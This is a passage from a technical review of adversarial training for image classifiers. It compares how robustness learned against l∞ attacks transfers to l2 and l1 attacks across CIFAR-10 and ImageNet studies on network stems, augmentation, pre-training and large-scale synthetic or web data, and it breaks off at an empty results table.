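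The bound is loose mainly because it includes all the variation over the target, even the part inside the l∞ ball that training already covers. It would still allow the loss to increase if T and S were identical. It is informative only when the variation over the whole target is small compared with the loss. PGD may also miss the worst pair of points, so the measured variation can be too low. For one regularised l2-trained network, the loss at ε2 = 1 was 1.51, above the estimated bound of 1.16.

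### Results after l∞ training

A loose bound can still suggest a good training method. Dai and colleagues trained networks in l∞ at 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack on larger targets. The last two columns give accuracy on the union of the source and the attack named:

| Network | λ | Clean | l∞, 8/255 | l∞, 12/255 | l2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% |
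| | 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0 | 85.9% | 49.9% | 28.7% | 20.9% |
| | 0.7 | 72.7% | 49.9% | 35.1% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0 | 79.7% | 44.4% | 26.1% | 30.8% |
| | 0.1 | 77.8% | 45.4% | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0 | 54.9% | 22.7% | 12.6% | 14.4% |
| | 0.2 | 49.0% | 25.0% | 16.5% | 15.8% |

Variation regularisation improves robust accuracy at a larger l∞ radius by 2 to 6 points. It has little effect on l2 accuracy, with changes ranging from a loss of half a point to a gain of 1.4 points. Over three training runs of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, average l2 accuracy was 24.7% without the extra term and 24.6% with it. The term can also reduce clean accuracy, by up to 13 points for the WideResNet. The largest gains were against the pixel-shifting attack, where the same WideResNet's accuracy rose from 2.3% to 25.3%.

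Two changes to the recipe improved l2 accuracy slightly more. Applying the variation term to the features just before the final layer, instead of to the output scores, raised the ResNet-18's l2 accuracy to 26.6% and left clean accuracy at 79.7%. Switching to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images, gave 28.0% without the variation term. Adding the term to TRADES lowered l2 accuracy to 26.5%. None of these changes came close to the 36.7% reached by MAX training on all the target attacks, including l2.

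The term works better with l2 training. For an l2-trained ResNet-18, it raised accuracy from 34.7% to 40.7% at ε2 = 1 and from 6.4% to 13.4% at ε∞ = 12/255, and lowered clean accuracy by only three points. Combined with perceptual training at a distance of 0.5, it greatly improved resistance to pixel-shifting but lowered both l∞ and l2 accuracy by about seven points.

The evidence for l1 is a set of curves at radii from about 5 to 20. Strengthening the variation term in l∞ training reduced the gap between the loss under l1 attack and the source loss. The loss under l1 attack did not necessarily fall, because the term also raises the source loss, which rose from 0.93 to 1.26 in the networks above. The regularised network was more accurate at large radii, most clearly against l∞ attacks.

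## Architecture, pre-training and augmentation on ImageNet, 2021 to 2023

Variation regularisation changed the training objective but barely affected l2 accuracy. On ImageNet, changing the network has had much larger effects, even with ordinary l∞ training. For *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer (ViT). A ViT cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes information between tokens through attention layers. The ResNet-50 was less robust than DeiT-S until Bai and colleagues replaced its ReLU units with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape that DeiT-S already used. Both networks then had 35.5% accuracy under l∞ AutoAttack at 4/255, which was evidence against the belief that transformers are inherently more robust.

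The ResNet-50 and the transformer differ widely in robustness to l2 and l1 attacks. Singh and colleagues tested the released networks at ε2 = 2 and ε1 = 75. The ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 18.2% in l2 and 3.9% in l1, while the transformer had 41.4% and 21.8%.

### Rebuilding a ResNet-50 part by part

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, looked for the parts responsible. They used ConvNeXt as a guide, a convolutional network that Liu and colleagues had designed by changing a ResNet one part at a time until it matched the best transformers. Croce and Hein went through the same changes and trained a network at each stage. Every network started from an ordinary classifier of the same design and then had 16 epochs of one-step l∞ training at 4/255. These are some of the results, in percent, on 1,000 images:

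| Design | Clean | l∞ | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| with GELU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| with patch stem | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| with patch stem and GELU | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| with patch stem, GELU and depth-wise convolutions | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |
| complete ConvNeXt-T | 65.2 | 37.9 | 29.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T with Layer Scale removed | 65.2 | 36.5 | 36.7 |

The first stage of a network, called the stem, shrinks the image before the main layers process it. In ResNet-50, the stem is normally a convolution with a 7×7 kernel, followed by pooling. Replacing these with a single layer that reads non-overlapping 4×4 patches more than doubled l2 accuracy and left l∞ accuracy about the same. Using the GELU activation function alone raised l∞ accuracy slightly but lowered l2 accuracy by three points. Combining the two changes improved both l∞ and l2 accuracy.

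Some later changes reversed part of the l2 gain. Layer Scale, which multiplies each channel of a block's output by a learned factor, raised l∞ accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered l2 accuracy by 7.2. Changing the shape of the residual blocks cut l2 accuracy from 39.3% to 28.9%, and the next change, using fewer activation and normalisation layers, brought it back to 37.0%. Over those two steps, l∞ accuracy fell by only four points. Croce and Hein trained each design once, so some of this may be variation between runs, but l2 accuracy can clearly change a good deal without a matching change in l∞ accuracy.

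The ablation did not test l1 attacks. To test them, Croce and Hein trained three of the designs for 100 epochs. The ResNet-50 with patch stem, GELU and depth-wise convolutions (which filter each channel separately) reached 44.0% in l∞, 34.3% in l2 and 11.2% in l1, compared with 36.7%, 19.2% and 3.9% for a ResNet-50 with GELU alone. ConvNeXt-T was better than the first model in l∞, at 46.2%, but worse in l2 and l1, at 30.6% and 9.2%. A few changes to the ResNet-50 therefore closed most of the l2 gap to DeiT-S, but less than half of the l1 gap.

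### PatchStem and ConvStem

Singh and colleagues followed this up with the largest study of transfer on ImageNet up to that time, and concentrated on the stem. They call the patch version PatchStem and compare it with ConvStem, a short stack of small overlapping convolutions. Xiao and colleagues had proposed such a stack for ViTs because it made ordinary training more stable. Adversarial training is harder, so Singh and colleagues expected that it might help there too. They designed a shorter version for ConvNeXt:

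| Stem | Layers | Pixels that affect one output position | Distance between positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt PatchStem | one 4×4 convolution, stride 4, then LayerNorm | 4×4 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt ConvStem | two 3×3 convolutions, stride 2, each with LayerNorm and GELU | 7×7 | 4 |
| ViT PatchStem | one 16×16 convolution, stride 16 | 16×16 | 16 |
| ViT ConvStem | four 3×3 convolutions, stride 2, each with LayerNorm and GELU | 31×31 | 16 |

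The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves between one output and the next, and LayerNorm rescales the activations to a standard range. In a PatchStem, the stride equals the kernel size, so each pixel affects only one output position, and the convolution is linear. A ConvStem halves the picture's width and height at each of several steps, applies a non-linear function after each step, and lets neighbouring output positions share pixels. With either stem, the main layers receive a 56 by 56 grid in ConvNeXt and a 14 by 14 grid in ViT. ConvStem adds only 2.9% to the computation of ConvNeXt-T and 8.1% to that of ViT-S.

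All the networks had l∞ training only, at 4/255 with two steps of APGD, and the tests ran the full AutoAttack on 5,000 images. Besides ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, Singh and colleagues included Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which makes tokens like a ViT but processes them with convolutions instead of attention. The three are similar in size, at 22 to 29 million parameters. The basic recipe was 50 epochs from random weights, with random cropping as the only augmentation. It gave these accuracies, in percent:

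| Network | Stem | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | PatchStem | 64.0 | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
| | ConvStem | 64.2 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 18.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | PatchStem | 60.5 | 31.7 | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| | ConvStem | 62.1 | 33.5 | 40.0 | 23.8 |
| ViT-S | PatchStem | 61.5 | 31.8 | 35.5 | 15.1 |
| | ConvStem | 62.8 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 20.4 |

On ConvNeXt-T, ConvStem raises accuracy by half a point under l∞ attacks, 11.3 points under l2 and 9.8 under l1. The two stems would look equal if compared only on clean and l∞ accuracy. On the isotropic network, ConvStem raises l1 accuracy from 4.0% to 23.8%. The ViT gains the least in l2 and l1, but its accuracy on both was higher to begin with.

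### What in the stem matters

ConvStem differs from PatchStem in several ways at once, so Singh and colleagues varied the layers of the ConvNeXt-T stem. For these tests they used a stronger recipe, with heavy augmentation and ordinary pre-training of everything behind the stem:

| First layer | Second layer | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, stride 4 (PatchStem) | none | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
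| 7×7, stride 4 | none | 46.6 | 38.4 | 17.6 |
| 7×7, stride 4 | 3×3, stride 1 | 43.6 | 37.9 | 15.7 |
| 7×7, stride 2 | 3×3, stride 2 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 18.7 |
| 5×5, stride 2 | 3×3, stride 2 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 21.2 |
| 3×3, stride 2 | 3×3, stride 2 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

Enlarging the kernel to 7×7 while keeping the stride at 4 makes neighbouring windows overlap, but this adds only 0.3 points of accuracy in l2 and 2.7 in l1. Most of the gain comes from shrinking the first kernel in a two-layer stem. As its size falls from 7 to 5 to 3, l1 accuracy rises from 18.7% to 21.2% to 27.7%, while l∞ accuracy hardly changes.

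Initialisation accounts for part of this pattern. The new stems started from random weights, whereas the PatchStem started from pre-trained ones. When Singh and colleagues also gave the 5×5 and 3×3 designs ordinary pre-training, the difference between the two was negligible on every measure. They kept the 3×3 design because it needs less computation. With a pre-trained stem, the 3×3 design's l1 accuracy was 24.6%, three percentage points lower than with a random one.

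The kernel-size pattern does not hold for ViT-S either. The stem with four 3×3 layers reached 43.3% in l∞ and 27.0% in l1. A stem that began with two 7×7 layers of stride 4 reached 39.3% in l∞ and 33.2% in l1, compared with 39.2% and 16.5% for the PatchStem. Singh and colleagues chose the 3×3 layers because their main aim was l∞ robustness, but a defender more concerned with sparse attacks might have chosen the 7×7 stem.

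Singh and colleagues also replaced InternImage's convolutional stem with a PatchStem. The network's l∞ accuracy stayed at 47.0%, while l2 accuracy fell from 48.5% to 47.2% and l1 accuracy from 25.9% to 24.5%. They count this as more support for ConvStem. The drops are consistent with that, but the effect is about a seventh of the one on ConvNeXt-T. With 5,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 0.6 points for a score near 25%, and each version was trained only once.

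### Clean pre-training, heavy augmentation and longer training

Singh and colleagues then improved the recipe in three steps and measured all three norms after each. They first replaced the random starting weights with those of an ordinary classifier, trained on the same ImageNet images without attacks. Next they added heavy augmentation: random colour and geometric changes (RandAugment), blends of two images (MixUp), rectangles pasted from another image (CutMix) and blanked-out rectangles (Random Erasing). Finally they trained for 300 epochs instead of 50. The table gives the change from each step, in points, in the order l∞ / l2 / l1:

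| Network | Clean pre-training | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, PatchStem | +4.5 / +13.5 / +10.1 | +4.9 / −4.3 / −4.0 | +2.1 / −0.1 / 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T, ConvStem | +4.6 / +2.2 / +1.1 | +5.3 / +5.4 / +4.9 | +2.0 / +0.6 / −0.1 |
| Isotropic, PatchStem | +7.2 / +17.5 / +13.0 | −0.4 / −1.8 / +0.7 | +5.7 / +0.1 / −2.8 |
| Isotropic, ConvStem | +8.3 / +6.2 / +3.1 | +0.3 / +1.0 / +2.0 | +3.8 / +2.0 / −1.0 |
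| ViT-S, PatchStem | +7.3 / −1.0 / −2.5 | +0.1 / +2.8 / +3.6 | +4.8 / +0.2 / −1.1 |
| ViT-S, ConvStem | +9.9 / +7.9 / +2.8 | −0.3 / 0.0 / +2.7 | +4.1 / +3.3 / +0.8 |

Clean pre-training raises every network's l∞ accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points. It also greatly improves l2 and l1 accuracy for the two convolutional networks with PatchStem, but slightly reduces both for the ViT with PatchStem. The effects of heavy augmentation are even less predictable. It raises l∞ accuracy by about five points for both versions of ConvNeXt-T, but l2 and l1 accuracy each fall by four points with PatchStem and rise by about five with ConvStem. Longer training takes six times the computation and mostly improves l∞ accuracy, while l1 accuracy changes by between −2.8 and +0.8 points.

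ConvStem's effect on ConvNeXt-T depends on the training recipe. Its large advantage under the basic recipe disappears after clean pre-training, when the two versions of the model both have 42.4% in l2 and have 18.9% and 19.7% in l1. Adding heavy augmentation restores the advantage, at 9.7 points in each norm.

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) had earlier advised against heavy augmentation, having found that the strong augmentation customary for transformers harms adversarial training. Its main network was XCiT, a transformer variant that applies attention across feature channels and includes convolutions in its blocks. With the customary recipe, XCiT-S kept 28.7% accuracy under l∞ attacks. It kept 41.8% with augmentation limited to cropping, flipping and colour changes, an attack radius that rose gradually over the first ten epochs,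 and ten times the usual weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Lighter augmentation accounted for 9.4 points of the 13.1-point gain. ConvNeXt-T failed to train with heavy augmentation.

Singh and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained ConvNeXt-T from random weights, but starting from a good ordinary classifier avoided it. They also tried Debenedetti and colleagues' light augmentation on their own pre-trained ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem. Its l∞ accuracy (45.3%) and l2 accuracy (45.6%) fell between those for basic and heavy augmentation. Its l1 accuracy, 19.6%, was no better than with cropping alone, and only heavy augmentation raised l1 accuracy, to 24.6%. With the new recipe, high weight decay cut the same network's l∞ accuracy from 47.5% to 27.5%.

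Two smaller tests covered the pre-training dataset and the training attack, which a developer would normally choose on l∞ accuracy alone. Pre-training on the much larger ImageNet-21k changed l∞ accuracy by less than half a point, and Singh and colleagues give no l2 or l1 results. Training ConvNeXt-T (PatchStem) on APGD instead of ordinary PGD raised l∞ accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered l2 accuracy by 1.0 and l1 accuracy by 1.6.

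### One network under five recipes

Three groups of researchers trained ConvNeXt-T with PatchStem, so it is possible to see how much l1 accuracy varies when the architecture stays the same:

| Start | Augmentation | Epochs | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | cropping only | 50 | 64.0 | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
| Ordinary classifier | cropping only | 50 | 69.4 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 18.9 |
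| Ordinary classifier | heavy | 300 | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| Ordinary classifier | light | 100 | 70.7 | 46.2 | 30.6 | 9.2 |
| Random | light | 110 | 71.6 | 44.4 | 45.3 | 21.8 |

The first three rows are from Singh and colleagues, the fourth is the network from the 2022 study by Croce and Hein, and the last is from Debenedetti and colleagues. Robustness to l1 attacks ranges from 8.8% to 21.8%. Of the four networks with more than 40% l∞ robustness, the most robust in l∞ ranks third among them in both l2 and l1.

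No single ingredient explains the order of the networks in the table. Heavy augmentation lowered transfer in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, but the network in the fourth row used none and still did poorly. The network in the second row did well starting from an ordinary classifier, but the one with the best transfer started from random weights. The recipes also differ in weight decay, learning rate and number of attack steps, and nobody has varied these one at a time while measuring l1 robustness.

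The ConvNeXt-T with PatchStem in the last row reaches 45.3% in l2 and 21.8% in l1, about three points below the best-trained ConvStem version (48.4% and 24.5%), so PatchStem does not prevent good transfer. But ConvStem seems to make good transfer less dependent on the training recipe. Across the four recipes of Singh and colleagues, the ConvStem version's l1 accuracy stayed between 18.6% and 24.6%, while the PatchStem version's ranged from 8.8% to 18.9%.

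The results are similar for small ViTs with PatchStem. Singh and colleagues' network has 7.5 points higher l∞ accuracy than Bai and colleagues' (44.0% against 36.6%), but its accuracy is 3.9 points lower against l2 attacks and 6.7 points lower against l1 attacks.

### ResNets, ConvNeXts and transformers compared

Singh and colleagues also scaled their networks up and tested them beside the public l∞-trained models. These are some of the results, in percent, with the number of parameters in millions:

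| Network | Parameters | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 67.4 | 35.5 | 18.2 | 3.9 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 69 | 68.8 | 38.1 | 22.1 | 4.5 |
| RobArch-L | 104 | 73.5 | 48.9 | 39.5 | 14.7 |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | 72.3 | 41.8 | 46.2 | 22.7 |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 | 73.8 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 23.7 |
| Swin-B | 88 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 29 | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
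| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 89 | 75.9 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 23 | 72.6 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B with ConvStem | 87 | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |

The older ResNets are far behind in every norm, and in l1 they have almost nothing. RobArch-L is a redesigned ResNet with four times the parameters of a ResNet-50, and it keeps 14.7%. All the others keep at least 22%. (Swin-B is a transformer that starts with small patches and shrinks the picture in stages, like a ConvNeXt.)

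ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B have parameter counts within 2% of each other and nearly the same clean accuracy. The ConvNeXt scores 1.5 points higher against l∞ attacks, while the ViT scores 7.2 points higher against l2 and 8.7 against l1. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither family is clearly better, which is fair if the defender cares mainly about l∞. For a defender who doesn't know which norm the attacker will use, the ViT is the better choice because its lowest score across the three norms is much higher.

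Increasing model size affects ConvNeXt and ViT differently. From ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, accuracy rises by 6.7 points in l∞ and 0.7 in l2 but falls by 1.2 in l1. From ViT-S to ViT-B, it rises by 6.6 points in l∞, 5.9 in l2 and 5.4 in l1. This difference may not hold at larger sizes. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, lists a ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem at 59.4% in l∞, 56.2% in l2 and 33.8% in l1, which is ten points higher in l1 than ConvNeXt-B, the next size down. Web-scale training later raised the best l2 and l1 results of l∞-trained models by about 14 and 13 points, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024).

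The isotropic ConvNeXt has no attention layers, but with ConvStem and 300 epochs it kept 49.2% in l2 and 27.8% in l1, about the same as ViT-S with ConvStem. Both models have an isotropic layout, in which a grid of 14 by 14 tokens passes through identical blocks without further shrinking. This layout may contribute more than attention to the ViTs' better transfer, although ConvNeXt-T, which lacks it, is only two to three points behind in l1.

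The advantage of ConvStem also shrinks as networks grow. The next table gives its effect, in points, after clean pre-training and 50 epochs with heavy augmentation:

| Network | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | +1.0 | +9.7 | +9.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | +0.1 | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| ViT-S | +4.8 | +9.8 | +9.7 |
| ViT-M | +1.6 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| ViT-B | +2.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |

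On ViT-M and ViT-B, ConvStem slightly lowers l1 accuracy. The change from ViT-S comes mostly from the PatchStem networks, whose l1 accuracy rises from 16.2% for ViT-S to 29.2% for ViT-M and 33.1% for ViT-B. Size may not be the only reason for this rise, because the three ViTs started from ordinary classifiers that different groups had trained with different recipes. The starting point can change l1 accuracy by ten points or more, as it did for ConvNeXt-T. The ConvNeXt-B figures also come from a stem with an extra layer. The two-layer stem had raised l2 accuracy by only 0.4 points and l1 accuracy by 0.3.

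All the l1 figures are for ε1 = 75, and Singh and colleagues didn't test their ConvStem networks at the much harder radius of 255. They also fine-tuned three networks to an l∞ radius of 8/255, where ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem had 33.2% robust accuracy against l∞ attacks, but they don't report l2 or l1 results for these networks.

### Why the stem might matter

In 2022, Croce and Hein conjectured that the patch stem helped ResNet-50 because a layer that reads separate patches acts as a kind of dimensionality reduction. In d dimensions, the l2 norm of a perturbation is at most √d times its l∞ norm. With fewer dimensions the two norms are therefore closer, and training against attacks in one should better prepare the network for attacks in the other.

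The argument has gaps. A 4×4 colour patch has 48 values, and a ResNet-50 stem normally produces 64 channels at each position, so the number of values doesn't fall. A lower d would also only bring the corners of the l∞ ball closer to its centre. The largest l2 ball inside it has the same radius in any dimension, so the guaranteed protection wouldn't grow. The later results are a more serious problem. If the benefit came from reading separate patches, ConvStem, whose windows overlap, should transfer worse than PatchStem, but at small sizes it transfers much better.

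In 2023, Singh, Croce and Hein called the cause an interesting open question. Croce and Hein's 2022 study may contain a clue. Its plots of l2 perturbations computed against undefended networks showed a grid that matched the patches, strongest for DeiT and fainter for XCiT. The grid suggests that some positions within a patch have more influence than others. An l1 attacker gains most from such positions, and l∞ training does little to even them out. This explanation is speculation, because the study did not include the same plots for l∞-trained networks. A direct test would measure how much the gradient of an l∞-trained network varies within each patch, with each kind of stem.

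Other groups have repeated only parts of the comparison. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) varied the stem of a ResNet-50 and tested it on the full ImageNet validation set under l∞ attacks, but not l2 or l1. With 4×4 kernels, reducing the stride from 4 to 3, 2 and 1, which increases the overlap between patches, raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 31.7% to 32.4%, 32.8% and 33.2%. This independently supports overlapping stems for l∞ robustness, though the gain is small.

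*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests all three norms at the same radii as Singh and colleagues. It fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks with l∞ attacks, using two loss functions, on six small datasets, including ones of flowers and aircraft. A ConvNeXt-B ranked first overall, and a convolutional network ranked first on each dataset. The ranking combines clean accuracy with robustness to the three norms and to common corruptions such as blur and snow, so it doesn't show whether the ViTs' advantage in l2 and l1 holds. The study also did not compare stems.

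Two of the study's findings bear on transfer. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning, networks with ordinary pre-training did best, and the best network with adversarial pre-training ranked ninth. After only five epochs, adversarially pre-trained networks ranked highest. The study also found that the correlation between a network's ranks on different kinds of test averaged 0.74 for convolutional networks, 0.82 for attention-based ones and 0.87 for hybrids. A good l∞ score may therefore predict robustness to l1 and l2 attacks less reliably for convolutional networks than for the other two types, although these averages also include clean images and corruptions.

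## More data and larger models, 2020 to 2026

On CIFAR-10, more training images and larger networks have greatly raised accuracy under l∞ attacks. Accuracy under l2 attacks has risen about as much as clean accuracy, and accuracy under l1 attacks, where measured, has risen very little. On ImageNet, the largest l∞-trained models are much more accurate than smaller ones under attacks in all three norms. The tests differ in radius, architecture and data, so it isn't clear why the results differ so much between the two datasets.

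### CIFAR-10 networks from 2019 and 2020

Croce and Hein measured the robustness of each public l∞-trained network in all three norms on 1,000 test images before fine-tuning it. The clean accuracies below come from RobustBench. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width. Three of the networks had extra training data, such as the 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues labelled with a classifier.

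| Network | Extra images | Clean | l∞, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom and colleagues) | no | 87.0% | 50.9% | 59.4% | 5.0% |
| WideResNet-34-20 (Gowal and colleagues) | no | 85.6% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 8.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon and colleagues) | yes | 89.7% | 59.1% | 65.7% | 8.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal and colleagues) | yes | 89.5% | 62.9% | 67.2% | 10.8% |
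| WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal and colleagues) | yes | 91.1% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by 14.7 percentage points in l∞, 7.5 in l2 and 3.1 in l1. The last two rows come from the same group and differ mainly in network size. The larger network gains 2.7 points in l∞, loses 2.7 in l1 and stays level in l2. With 1,000 images, an l1 score near 8% has a sampling error of about 0.9 points, so the l1 loss may be partly due to chance.

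Extra images raised l∞ accuracy more than model size did. RobustBench also lists a WideResNet-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained without extra images. It has 57.1% l∞ accuracy, only 0.3 points more than their smaller WideResNet-34-20, while the version trained with extra images has 65.9%. Croce and Hein did not test the version without extra images, so the effect of the images alone on l2 and l1 accuracy is unknown.

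Networks trained on l2 attacks gained more l2 robustness from scaling than networks trained on l∞ attacks. Croce and Hein's l2-trained ResNet-50 had 70.3% accuracy under l2 attacks, and the l2-trained WideResNet-70-16 had 81.7%, a rise of 11.4 points. The l∞-trained networks of the same designs reached 84% and 82% of those scores, so they also became more robust to l2 attacks with scale but did not catch up with the l2-trained networks.

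### Synthetic images

Later groups generated their extra images with diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise step by step. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, reached 70.69% l∞ accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, without any outside photographs. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, list l2 results for these and similar l∞-trained models. All the robust accuracies are from AutoAttack, and the last column is clean accuracy minus l2 accuracy:

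| Network | Synthetic images | Clean | l∞, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | Points lost to l2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62% | 55.27% | 62.28% | 22.34 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.43% | 63.96% | 66.72% | 24.71 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% | 70.25% | 22.19 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 69.78% | 23.47 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% | 72.00% | 22.35 |

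Clean accuracy and l2 accuracy both rise by 9.7 points from the first row to the last. An l2 attack therefore lowers accuracy by as much in the best of these models as in the one trained without synthetic images. The drop from l∞ attacks, which the models were trained against, shrinks from 29 points to 23.

Even with more images, the larger WideResNet again improves only in l∞, gaining 3.4 points there and losing 0.5 in l2. A version that Peng and colleagues redesigned for robustness gains another 0.4 points in l∞ but loses 1.1 in l2. Wang and colleagues also trained for l2 and reached 84.86% in that norm. Their l∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 reaches 82% of that score in l2, the same share as in 2020.

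Huang and colleagues found a way to use diffusion models that helps more in l2. During adversarial training, a frozen diffusion model processes a slightly noisy copy of the clean image while the classifier processes the attacked image. An extra term in the loss rewards the classifier for producing similar internal features:

$$L = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda \cos\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\, h_{\text{diff}}(x_t)\big)$$

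Here L_AT is the adversarial training loss, h gives the classifier's features, h_diff gives the diffusion model's features for the noisy copy x_t, and g is a small network that translates between the two. With 20 million synthetic images, this alignment term raised the WideResNet-28-10's accuracy by 0.6 points against l∞ attacks, 1.5 against l2 attacks and 0.7 on clean images.

They repeated the comparison on ImageNet with 4 million synthetic images, starting from networks that had already learned general image features without labels:

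| Network | l∞ training with | Clean | l∞, 4/255 | l2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet only | 71.9% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| | synthetic images | 74.4% | 54.3% | 43.5% |
| | synthetic images and alignment | 76.3% | 56.4% | 47.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 73.8% | 51.6% | 53.3% |
| | synthetic images | 74.7% | 54.9% | 50.8% |
| | synthetic images and alignment | 76.9% | 55.5% | 55.8% |

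Synthetic images raised the ViT's l∞ accuracy by 3.3 points but lowered its l2 accuracy by 2.5. Adding the alignment term then raised l2 accuracy by five points, more than offsetting the loss, and l∞ accuracy by 0.7. Testing only l∞ accuracy would have missed the larger gain in l2.

Much less is known about l1 robustness. The main comparisons by Huang and colleagues cover only l∞ and l2, and RobustBench has no l1 ranking. These sources don't show whether training on 50 million synthetic images would raise a WideResNet's l1 robust accuracy above the 5% to 11% of the older networks.

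The highest l∞ scores on CIFAR-10 are now close to 75%. The network at the top of Bunzel's list, which has an added layer called MeanSparse, scores 75.28%, but RobustBench reports that an attack adapted to that layer lowers the score to 73.10%. The top model on RobustBench's list as of April 2026 was a WideResNet-94-16 with 73.71%, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), trained with 300 million synthetic images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% for a ViT-L/2 trained for 10,000 epochs. They also report 86.06% in l2, but that model was trained separately on l2 attacks, so the figure does not measure transfer from l∞ training.

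### How AdvXL trains on a billion images

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* expanded l∞ training from ImageNet's 1.3 million images to more than a billion. To save computation, its method, AdvXL, starts with a long stage that trains on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, or 84 by 84 for the largest models, and uses only one or two PGD steps. A much shorter second stage uses 224 by 224 images and three steps. For a ViT-B on ImageNet, shrinking the images cut computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD by two points, while leaving out the second stage lowered it by 13 points.

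Web images come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, to turn each caption into a vector. The text encoder stays frozen. The image encoder learns to give an attacked image a vector closer to its own caption's than to those of the other captions in the batch. If u_i is the vector of attacked image i, v_j is the vector of caption j and τ is a scaling constant, half of the loss is

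$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

The other half of the loss swaps the roles of images and captions, and the full loss is the average of the two halves. PGD searches the l∞ ball for the change that raises this loss most. The model classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with text vectors for the class names.

The scaling experiments give clean accuracy and l∞ accuracy under 20-step PGD. The larger datasets were added to ImageNet:

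| Network | Added data | Clean | l∞, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400 million) | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 83.3% | 68.2% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-H is hardly more robust than ViT-L. With ImageNet-21K, it is 2.2 points better than ViT-L, so the larger network needs more data to show a clear advantage. Part of the gains from larger datasets came from longer training. When ViT-L trained on ImageNet-21K for the same number of samples as on ImageNet, it gained 1.4 points in l∞, compared with 3.6 for the longer run.

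### AdvXL's l2 and l1 results

The AdvXL paper gives l2 and l1 accuracies only for its two largest models, so they can't show at which step the robustness in those norms improved. All the training used l∞ attacks. The AutoAttack tests used radii of 4/255, 2 and 75, as Singh and colleagues had done, and their ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem is the best comparison:

| Network | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
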